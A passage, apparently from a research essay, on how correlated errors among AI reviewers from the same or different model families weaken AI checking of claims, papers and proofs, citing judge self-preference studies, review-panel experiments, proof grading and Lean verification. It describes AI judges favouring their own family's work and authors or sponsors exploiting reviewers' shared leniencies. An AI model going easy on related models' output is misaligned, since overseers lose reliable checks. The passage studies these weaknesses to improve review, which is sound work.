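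Using a different method, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group.

Better models make fewer shared mistakes, so they still make a better panel, even though a larger proportion of their mistakes are shared. Suppose two weak reviewers each accept 20% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.3, and two strong reviewers each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.5. The weak reviewers jointly accept 8.8% of false claims, and the strong ones 2.6%. However, the second strong reviewer catches only 48% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 56% in the weak pair.

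Wrong answer keys could also explain part of the trend. If 3% of a test's questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, these questions make up about a tenth of the recorded errors of a model that misses 30% of the test, and nearly a third for a model that misses 10%. Good models would all give the same correct answer to these questions and be marked wrong for it.

Both studies mostly tested models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which are several generations old. Chen has newer data from 15 models by nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, the mean error correlation was 0.528 between models from the same developer and 0.459 between models from different developers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.402 and 0.380. If two reviewers each accepted 10% of false claims and their errors were this correlated, using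 models from different developers would lower the share of false claims that both accept from 5.8% to 5.1% on the easier tests and from 4.6% to 4.4% on the harder one. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families, and their mean correlation was still 0.39.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a counterexample to the idea that the best models always fail together. It compared how far models' responses deviated from what was wanted on 62 tasks. These deviations had a mean correlation of 0.90 within a group of frontier models, but a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers. With only 62 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the Claude–Gemini correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.36, so the result is consistent with both independent errors and the moderate correlations that other studies have found.

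Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models and found that they chose the same wrong answers about twice as often as expected. Ding also had many answers from each model to every question, which showed how consistently it answered. On the 12 to 15 questions that both models in a pair got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 84% to 93% of the time, on average, and the Claude models 70% to 87%, so asking again would not have raised much suspicion. All four models were marked wrong on six of the 46 questions, but on one of these they all answered D when the official answer was B, and the official answer may well be mistaken. The sample is far too small to estimate how often GPT and Claude reviewers would make the same confident mistake, but it does show that they can.

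### Why crossing families barely reduced false agreement

Gorbett and colleagues tested the rule of thumb most directly. They had 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge claims in five datasets. They compared the families using probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe compares the activity with the averages for known true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a dividing line between the two groups.

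| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but it lowered false agreement by only 0.9 percentage points with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic probes. The sample partly explains this. Two of the five families had a single model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than the rest. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. With mass-mean probes, it stayed at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for cross-family pairs. Among pairs of models of similar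 size, even the difference in correlation was no longer statistically significant, although few pairs remained.

Error rates explain the rest. For mass-mean probes in the fairer comparison, correlation added shared errors on 4.9% of false claims when the pair came from the same family and 3.8% when it crossed families. In both cases, the pair also shared errors on about 5% of false claims that would be expected even from independent reviewers, and no choice of family could have changed that share.

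When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' own yes-or-no answers with mass-mean probes, which were more accurate, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The part expected if errors were independent fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the extra part barely changed. Better accuracy removed more than four times as much false agreement as using models from different families did.

Model family can matter, and how much it matters changes as reviewers improve. The table applies Gorbett and colleagues' two mass-mean correlations, 0.36 and 0.26, to pairs of reviewers with different false acceptance rates.

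| Each reviewer accepts | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of false claims | 16.6% | 14.5% | 13% |
| 10% of false claims | 4.2% | 3.3% | 21% |
| 1% of false claims | 0.37% | 0.27% | 27% |

Using reviewers from different families does little to reduce shared mistakes among poor reviewers, because most of their overlap is due to chance. Nearly all the overlap between very good reviewers comes from the correlation, so the same drop in correlation removes over a quarter of their shared mistakes. But very good reviewers from different families probably would not have a correlation as low as 0.26, given what Kim and Goel and their colleagues found about accuracy.

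Individual pairs also differed from each other far more than the two groups did. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, so testing a few candidate pairs on relevant claims can help an organizer much more than choosing by developer alone. The experiment also differed from reviewing a proof in that the claims were short, the models could not reason before judging, and none of the claims came from the models themselves. Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's work.

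### Models judging their own family's work

Shared blind spots should cause a reviewer to miss more errors when it checks proofs written by a model from its own family than when it checks a fixed set of claims. The errors in those proofs are the family's own, while a fixed set doesn't overrepresent any family's mistakes. Several experiments have tested this, usually using the term "judge" for the reviewer.

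Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. Judges accepted more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). The correlation between similarity and a judge's marks averaged 0.84. After controlling for the answering model's accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65 and generally lower for larger judges.

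A judge can favor related models because it makes the same mistakes they do. If it works out its own answer and marks others by comparison, it will accept any wrong answer that matches its own. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading all the others on HELM. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer. More accurate models scored too low, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

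Favoritism by AI judges toward their own model family is hard to measure because stronger families deserve to win more often. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families choose the better of two answers, 9,312 times in all, and no judge saw its own answers. Measured by how much more often a judge picked its own family than the others, Qwen appeared to have a 16-point bias and Yi appeared to have none. Awuni and colleagues instead measured how much more each family's judge supported that family's answers than the other three judges did. By this measure every family showed a bias, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6.

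Familiarity may be a large part of the reason. A judge found its own family's text about twice as predictable, word piece by word piece, as other text, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. (These were not good judges, incidentally. On 55% of the pairs they changed their choice when the answers appeared in the opposite order.)

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding authors' names removed only about 8% of judges' bias toward their own answers, as we would expect if familiarity causes the bias. Judges also favored answers from their own model family about as much as their own. Hiding the author's name therefore can't make a Claude model a neutral reviewer of a Claude-written proof.

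Other results are weaker or negative. *CAREBench* (2026) found only modest leniency toward judges' own model families in 7,489 decisions about child safety. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such leniency in any of three families after controlling for the question, the answer's real quality and outside judges' opinions.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pose the most serious challenge to the idea that AI judges favor their own answers, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They point out that a judge sees its own wrong answers only on questions it failed, where it is likely to be a poor judge of any answer. When they replaced the judge's wrong answers to such questions with another model's wrong answers, its preference mostly stayed the same. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, judges' uncertainty on questions they had failed accounted for an average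 of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

Some bias remained, particularly in larger models. Qwen2.5-32B gave its own inferior answers a 22.3% chance of being the better one, 11.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on a reading test, the difference was slightly negative.

The reviewer accepts something false under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If a reviewer accepts its family's bad proofs because it can't follow the mathematics, a stronger model from the same family would help, and an equally weak model from another family would not. If it accepts them because they read like its own work, only a reviewer from a different family helps.

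*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating the two for accept-or-reject verdicts. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh session, without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a reviewer that accepts 10% of other models' false claims would accept 20% to 49% of its own. The effect is large, but these were weak models, which accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average.

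When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again from scratch, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

### Experiments with cross-family checking

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison. The study tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science, and had models check their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a solver is right 60% of the time and a reviewer accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones, 93% of the accepted solutions are correct and the gain is 33 percentage points. If the reviewer accepts 40% of the wrong ones, the gain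 drops to 17 points.

For the strongest models tested, gains from checking were largest when the reviewer and solver came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family, including their own, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Self-checking may help so little because reasoning models already check their work while solving, so the mistakes left in a finished solution are ones they have already missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

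Lu and colleagues also found that, among 108 pairs of models from different families, the reviewer accepted more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more alike, so family is only a proxy for similarity. It was a rough proxy in this study. The DeepSeek models had at most 72 billion parameters, so they must have been the smaller ones built on Qwen and Llama, not the 671-billion-parameter R1. Some "cross-family" pairs therefore had related base models, and the real benefit of an unrelated reviewer may be larger than the study suggests. Gains were highest in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. But these problems had short final answers, and a reviewer of a long proof doesn't have that advantage.

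Song tested newer models on longer documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean), each with five planted errors, and various models reviewed them. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). The numbers depend on which runs are combined, but the worst mixed pair (44.7%) found more errors than the best pair of Claude reviews.

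On the 29 documents with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer in that run, so much of the benefit of adding a second family may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song says the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Song's counts also show how far the reviewers were from being independent. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65. This gives an error correlation of about 0.31, close to what others have measured across model families on quite different tasks.

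Two other results in Song are reasons not to choose a reviewer by family alone. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 20% of the errors on average, fewer than Claude found in its own work (27%). Reviewers from other developers also sometimes raised false alarms. Song attributes about 9% of these to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, most often when a reviewer wrongly claimed that a tool or feature did not exist.

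### When a different family is worth having

The studies address different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gorbett and colleagues asked whether two reviewers from different families overlook different false claims, and found that they do, but only slightly. Lu and Jin and their colleagues asked whether a model is bad at reviewing its own work or that of other models in its family. The evidence for this is stronger, although Roytburg and colleagues show that a lack of ability could explain part of it.

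Using a reviewer from a different family helps most when an AI model wrote the proof or a large part of it. In that case, at least one strong reviewer should come from outside that model's family, which usually takes no more than another call to a different company's service. If a person wrote the proof unaided, no reviewer shares a family with the author, so using a different family still helps, but less.

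When two candidates for second reviewer are about equally accurate, the one from a different family than the first reviewer is better. But a good reviewer from the same family is better than a poor one from another. Suppose the first reviewer accepts 10% of false claims, and a second from the same family also accepts 10%, with an error correlation of 0.36 between them. Replacing the second with a reviewer from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, makes the pair less likely to accept the same false claim only if the replacement accepts fewer than about 15% of false claims. Zubeldia and colleagues' systems differed by much more than those five percentage points when given the same short prompt.

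When every reviewer must approve a claim, adding a reviewer from another model family can only make the panel stricter, even if that reviewer is weak, whereas replacing a stronger reviewer with a weak one could make it less strict. A sponsor with money for three reviews could reasonably use the strongest available model, the strongest model from another family, and a third reviewer whose errors on a test overlap least with theirs.

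Some mistakes occur whichever families the reviewers come from. Chen's 15 models, from nine developers, all got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong in the easier set and the same 6 of 200 wrong in the harder one, though a few of those questions may have faulty answer keys.

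## Shared errors in AI reviews of scientific papers and mathematical proofs

Nearly all the error correlations given so far come from multiple-choice questions or short claims with known answers. Scientific papers have no answer key, so researchers who study how well AI models review them have to choose a substitute, such as the weaknesses that human reviewers listed or experts' opinions of each criticism. The results depend heavily on that choice.

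### Eight models reviewing the same conference papers

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, used human reviewers' records as their standard. They took 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025 and gave them to up to eight models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families. They followed the papers through four stages: independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, discussion among the reviewers, and the decision of the area chair, who weighs the reviews.

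A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. If each model is as accurate as one person and people's errors are unrelated, Kish's formula gives a mean error correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 among the models. The real figure is probably a bit higher, because human reviewers' errors are also correlated.

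The eight reviews combined still left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This is not necessarily the share of the papers' real flaws that the models overlooked, because some human criticisms are wrong and many are matters of taste. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) also notes that the main measure doesn't count problems that only the models noticed.

When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Suppose human reviewers would give a paper 5 out of 10, and three models give it 5, 7 and 9. If the models discuss the paper and all settle on 7, their average is still 2 points above the human rating. An organizer who sees only the final ratings would be more confident for no good reason, so the ratings from before the discussion are worth keeping.

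Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviews had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Nine AI adjudicators gave little protection against the AI reviewers' shared errors because they all relied on the same reviews. The researchers had them decide whether to accept papers, using either the AI reviews or the original human reviews. According to Newsroom America, all nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them rejected it when they read the human reviews.

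The difference of 5.4 percentage points probably overstates how much worse the AI reviews were. The conference had based its decision on the human reviews, so adjudicators who read them would tend to reach the same decision even if the AI reviews were just as good. A fairer test would use reviews from people the conference hadn't consulted. Conference decisions are also an unreliable standard. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

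### How much AI reviews overlap

Kim, Yoon and colleagues used experts' judgments of individual criticisms as a more direct standard. They chose 82 papers with public official reviews and pre-review versions from *Nature* and its sister journals. Agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the pre-review versions, with access to any supplementary files and code, and made up to five criticisms each. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 human and AI criticisms on whether they were correct, whether they mattered, and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for them.

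To measure overlap, the researchers compared criticisms in pairs, one from each of two reviews of the same paper. A pair overlapped if both criticisms made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. For example, a complaint about missing error bars in Figure 2 wouldn't overlap with one about the figure's colors. Overlap occurred in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3% of pairs from two humans and 5% of pairs from an AI reviewer and a human.

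The 21% overlap between AI reviews is close to the maximum for reviews of their length. Two identical lists of four points match in only 4 of the 16 possible pairs, or 25%, and the AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms. Most points in one AI review therefore probably had a counterpart in another. Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, and two identical reviews of that length would match in only about 11% of pairs. Relative to these maximums, the AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as the humans, compared with seven times in the raw figures. The limit of five criticisms may also have pushed the models toward the same few major problems.

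The 3% overlap for humans is also close to the measurement's error rate. GPT-5.4 classified the 65,704 pairs, and when Kim, Yoon and colleagues tested it on 164 pairs they had labeled by hand, it wrongly matched 3.2% of those that did not overlap. They corrected for such mistakes, but the correction is about as large as the result. The human rate is therefore uncertain, but the conclusion that AI reviewers overlap much more still holds.

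Two reviewers share an error when they miss the same flaw or make the same wrong criticism. Their reviews can also overlap without any error, as when both correctly point out that a control experiment is missing. Suppose a paper has ten serious flaws. If each reviewer finds nine, they have at least eight in common, and at most one flaw is missed by both. If each finds only one flaw, and the two flaws are different, their reviews don't overlap, but both miss the other eight.

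The study's coverage figures are therefore more informative about shared misses. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a human reviewer made, and three AI reviewers together raised 46%. If they had covered points independently, three would have raised 1 − 0.73³ = 61%. Part of this shortfall arises because some criticisms are harder to think of than others, which would also limit a panel of people. The three models together missed 41% of the human criticisms that the scientists rated as correct, significant and well supported.

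For 83% of the human criticisms, at least one of the three AI reviewers criticized the same part of the paper. So in about two-thirds of the cases where all three missed the human's point, at least one had found a different fault with the same passage, equation or figure. An organizer who asks only which parts of a proof each reviewer examined will therefore learn little about whether any of them found the gap.

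The AI reviewers also had 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share. Three of these caused most of the incorrect criticisms: knowing too little about a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread across long files, and exaggerating minor issues. An author can rebut an incorrect criticism, but a model that loses track of an appendix may also miss an error in it.

These results don't count against adding one AI reviewer to a human panel. An AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human reviewer's points, and a second human raised 26%, so the first AI reviewer repeats human points about as often as another person would. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists rated 82% of those correct.

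If human reviewers at machine learning conferences cover each other's points at the same 26% rate, and do so independently, it would take about 2.5 to 3.7 of them to reduce the share of missed weaknesses to the 33% to 47% that Wei and colleagues found. This rough comparison is consistent with the score-based estimate that eight models are equivalent to 2.4 to 3.0 people.

### Similar reviews and very different scores

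Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared human and AI reviews of submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference. They describe a "hivemind effect" in which AI reviews agree too much, both with other reviews of the same paper and with reviews of different papers. A comment that would fit any paper gives no evidence about the one under review. Some of the similarity may only be stylistic, because part of the analysis counts reused phrases, and two reviewers can use the same stock sentences while reaching different judgments.

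Authors can exploit preferences that AI reviewers share. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after a language model rewrote them, a gain they put at 7.3 percentage points in the predicted chance of acceptance. If several reviewers reward the same style, one rewrite raises all their scores.

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated the same 150 papers and disagreed widely. A model called Jev gave an average rating of 8.43, close to "accept", while Claude Haiku gave 3.95, or "borderline reject". Rank correlations between pairs of models, which equal 1 when both models put the papers in the same order, ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

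Some of these models would approve the same papers, although they are clearly not copies of one another. Jev and two Gemini models, Flash and Pro, rated 99%, 96% and 99% of the papers "weak accept" or better. However the models' errors are related, all three must have approved at least 94% of the papers, whereas ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions. Models from the same family also seem to be similarly strict here, since Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet recommended only 7% to 17% of the papers. A sponsor who knew these figures could choose Jev and the two Gemini models and get three approvals for almost any paper without hiding any refusals. The reviews cost 5.8 cents each on average.

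### Good reviewers in a redundant panel

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the best case so far for AI reviewers. They used 134 human reviews of 124 drafts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on faculty members' drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews did.

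King and Worthington recognize that an AI judge may favor AI reviews, so they chose a judge from another model family, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style mattered, and checked claims against the drafts. Zubeldia and colleagues found a small sign of such a bias. One of them judged whether reviews had caught planted errors in 132 cases, without seeing the verdicts of a panel of AI judges. The human and the panel agreed on 127. In the other five, the panel gave the reviewer credit and the human did not, which raised the measured detection rate from 31.1% to 34.8%. That is only one paper, and a bias of this size could not produce wide margins.

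The scientists in the *Nature*-family study judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as that reviewer. The limit of five criticisms probably raised the models' scores, because a reviewer with room for only five will leave out the weaker ones, although Kim, Yoon and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the models.

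The top-rated humans' criticisms were correct more often than GPT-5.2's (92.3% versus 86.2%). King and Worthington found the reverse with a newer model and a different kind of judge. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time.

These results are consistent with those of Wei and colleagues, who also found that single models did well. King and Worthington compared individual reviews, which can't show how often several AI reviewers would miss the same flaw. rapidPeer also asks reviewers to help authors revise, so its reviews test how well reviewers give useful advice more than how well they certify papers.

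A small calculation shows how an excellent reviewer can be a poor addition to a panel. Let an AI reviewer miss 20% of serious flaws and a human expert miss 40%. Two AI reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 both miss

0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%

of the flaws. An AI reviewer and a human whose misses are unrelated both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. The human is the worse reviewer but the better second reviewer. This advantage disappears if the human's misses have a correlation of about 0.2 with the AI reviewer's, so it depends on people really overlooking different things.

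Using several AI reviewers still works well for collecting possible problems, because only one of them has to notice each problem. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, the best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The combined list would also contain every system's false alarms, which Litvak did not count. The combined reviews missed 7% in Litvak's test and 33% to 47% in Wei and colleagues', perhaps because planted errors are definite mistakes, while many of the weaknesses that conference reviewers raise are matters of judgment.

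### Models grading mathematical proofs

Proofs can be judged by a firmer standard than conference papers, since specialists can usually agree on whether an argument is valid. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI judges' marks for university-level proofs with human marks. Four judges were too generous, by up to 0.18, 0.20, 0.30 and, for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.36. Human graders gave the best prover, Gemini 3.0 Pro, an average of 0.91, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's graph theory proofs an average of 0.50. A judge that added 0.36 to the graph theory average would raise it to 0.86, close to the best prover's overall average.

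If all four judges overmarked the same proofs by those amounts, averaging their marks would still leave the result too high by 0.26.

A model that overmarks its own proofs may overmark all proofs. Testing whether it is especially lenient toward its own requires comparing how much it overmarks them with how much it overmarks other models' proofs. Lu and colleagues' results on self-checking and the experience with *QED* both suggest such leniency, but nobody can yet reliably quantify it for full proofs.

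Full solutions make it possible to see where a shared error came from. In *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, three models each attempted 15 competition problems and then checked one another's solutions. They made 11 errors. Eight were solutions cut off by a length limit, and in another case a model refuted its own answer but submitted it anyway. In the other two, models independently reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step, so these were probably one mistake made by two models. The sample is tiny, but this shared mistake accounts for two of the three errors in completed solutions.

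Larger comparisons should become easier. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) comes with data on each anonymized submission to a mathematics challenge, including the human evaluation and the evaluations by Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Anyone can use these data to count how often two models from the same family, or from different families, both accepted a proof that the human evaluators rejected.

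### First Proof's third batch

The best human grading of AI proofs comes from First Proof (2026), a nonprofit whose research-level challenge OpenAI attempted in February. In October it tested five systems on ten unpublished problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, without human help. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the grading as double blind, so the referees did not know which system had written a proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that two or three referees graded each submission on a scale from −1 to 1, with at least 0.5 counting as correct.

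| System | Models it used | Model families | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two Claude models (Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5) | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 1 | 0 |

ProofCouncil, the only system that mixed model families, came first, but this is weak evidence for mixing families. It builds on GPT-6 Astra and solved two more of the ten problems than Astra alone, a difference that could easily be chance. ProofCouncil also cost $1,888, about 52 times Astra's $36, and First Proof attributes gains over a single query to Astra to greater use of computing power. MerLean, also built on Astra, solved fewer problems than Astra alone, so the software around a model can make its results worse.

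A proper test would run ProofCouncil with only OpenAI models at the same cost. In the meantime, First Proof has published the systems' logs, which may show whether a Claude or Gemini model objected to the proof that failed.

The results also indicate how well the systems judged their own work. First Proof gave negative scores for wrong answers to encourage systems to submit nothing when they were unsure. Siege, which Anthropic provided, declined to answer five problems, and the referees found only three of its five submissions correct. Every submission from Humanize contained major errors. In both cases, models from one family produced the proofs, and no outside reviewer could block their submission.

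First Proof receives unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose models it tests. Double-blind grading limits the influence of this funding on the scores, though not on the choice of problems or rules. Such grading is also a much higher standard than most developers use. For example, the developers of Ansatz, a system described in *Continual Graph Memory*, tried it on the same ten problems. A second language model compared Ansatz's results with the published answers, and the paper describes these grades as "not proof reviews".

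### The errors missing from the arXiv audit

Tim Gehrunger, who leads the ProofCouncil team, also worked on the arXiv audit mentioned earlier, in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples. The numbers of papers follow from the full breakdown by severity in Proofs and Prompts.

| Result for each paper | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major error (a central claim needs reworking) | 5.95% (39 papers) | 1.46% (2) |
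| Minor error (simple to repair) | 30.49% (200) | 16.06% (22) |
| Literal gap, but the intent is clear | 27.9% (183) | 21.9% (30) |
| No counterexample found | 35.67% (234) | 60.58% (83) |

The recent rate of major errors is based on two papers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 5.2%, so the drop is probably real but could be much smaller than fourfold. The rise in papers with no counterexample is stronger evidence of a change.

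Major errors fell by 75%, minor errors by 47% and literal gaps by 22%. This fits Gehrunger's suggestion that some authors had already run an AI check, since they would most want to fix the worst errors. But if they used models like the auditor's, the audit can no longer measure how many errors remain.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a major error, and an auditor's model finds 60% of such errors. If authors don't screen their papers first, the audit reports errors in 60 papers, or 6%. If every author first screens with a model that also finds 60% and fixes what it finds, 40 papers still contain a major error. The audit then finds 24 of them and reports 2.4% if the two models make independent mistakes, but finds none and reports 0% if the models are identical. The true error rate after screening is 4% in both cases.

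Gehrunger also suggests that part of the drop may have occurred because recent papers are more often partly AI-generated, and a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI-generated argument. To that extent, the drop would not reflect a lower true error rate. Because the method searches for counterexamples, it can expose false theorems but not broken proofs of true ones.

*To Err Is Human* (2025), an earlier audit, found the opposite trend in published AI papers. Its AI checker found more mistakes per NeurIPS paper over the years, even when it read only the first ten pages. It reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of papers from ICLR, 30.8% from NeurIPS and 36.0% from the journal TMLR. More than half of all the mistakes it found were in mathematics or formulas. These rates, too, depend on what the checker can detect.

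Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spots can make matters worse by making it seem that fewer errors remain than really do. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate the total number of errors in a paper by multiplying the numbers that two reviewers find, then dividing by the number they have in common. If there are 100 errors and two independent reviewers each find 60, they should have 36 in common, and the estimate is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which is correct. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they should have 48 in common, and the estimate drops to 75. Together they have found 72 errors, so the estimated number remaining is 3, when the true number is 28.

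Human experts could check for this by refereeing a random sample of the 83 recent papers in which GPT-6.1 Sol found no counterexample. Planting errors in recent papers would take less work and would show what share of the errors the model misses, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

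## What a formal proof checker settles and what it leaves to reviewers

The three papers that OpenAI withdrew from its October release had a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). An AI reviewer can miss a wrong sign, especially if it has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the proof. Lean checks every step against fixed rules, so a wrong sign makes the check fail. But Lean cannot tell whether the theorem it checked is the one in the paper, so people and AI reviewers still have to judge that.

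### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has two separate parts, as in this small example:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The formal statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, which means that both sides are equal once Lean computes them, so Lean would reject `rfl` as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5.

In longer proofs, the author writes higher-level instructions, and the outer layers of Lean expand them into elementary steps. These layers are large and may contain mistakes, but nobody has to trust them, because a much smaller program called the kernel checks the finished steps. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, comments on proposals to restrict the outer layers and insists that the kernel has to reject a bad step on its own, whatever the other layers let through.

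Suppose a model wrongly believes that a lemma about finite sets also holds for infinite ones. In a paper, it may write "the infinite case is similar," and a reviewer from the same model family may accept the remark because it is familiar. In Lean, the model has to derive the infinite case, and it cannot finish the proof because no valid derivation exists. Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, has no training data and does not read English, so the model's beliefs cannot influence it. Bugs can still make the kernel wrong, but they are unrelated to how convincing an argument looks.

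The kernel's check also depends on Lean's underlying logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that logic of this type and ordinary set theory can each be translated into the other, if the set theory includes extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A mathematician who accepts those assumptions has little reason to worry about the logic.

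Until recently, people wrote formal proofs, which took a long time. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Anthropic's AI system produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Such a system often translates the statement as well as the proof. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* treats these as separate tasks, and Lean catches bad translations only in the proof.

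### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

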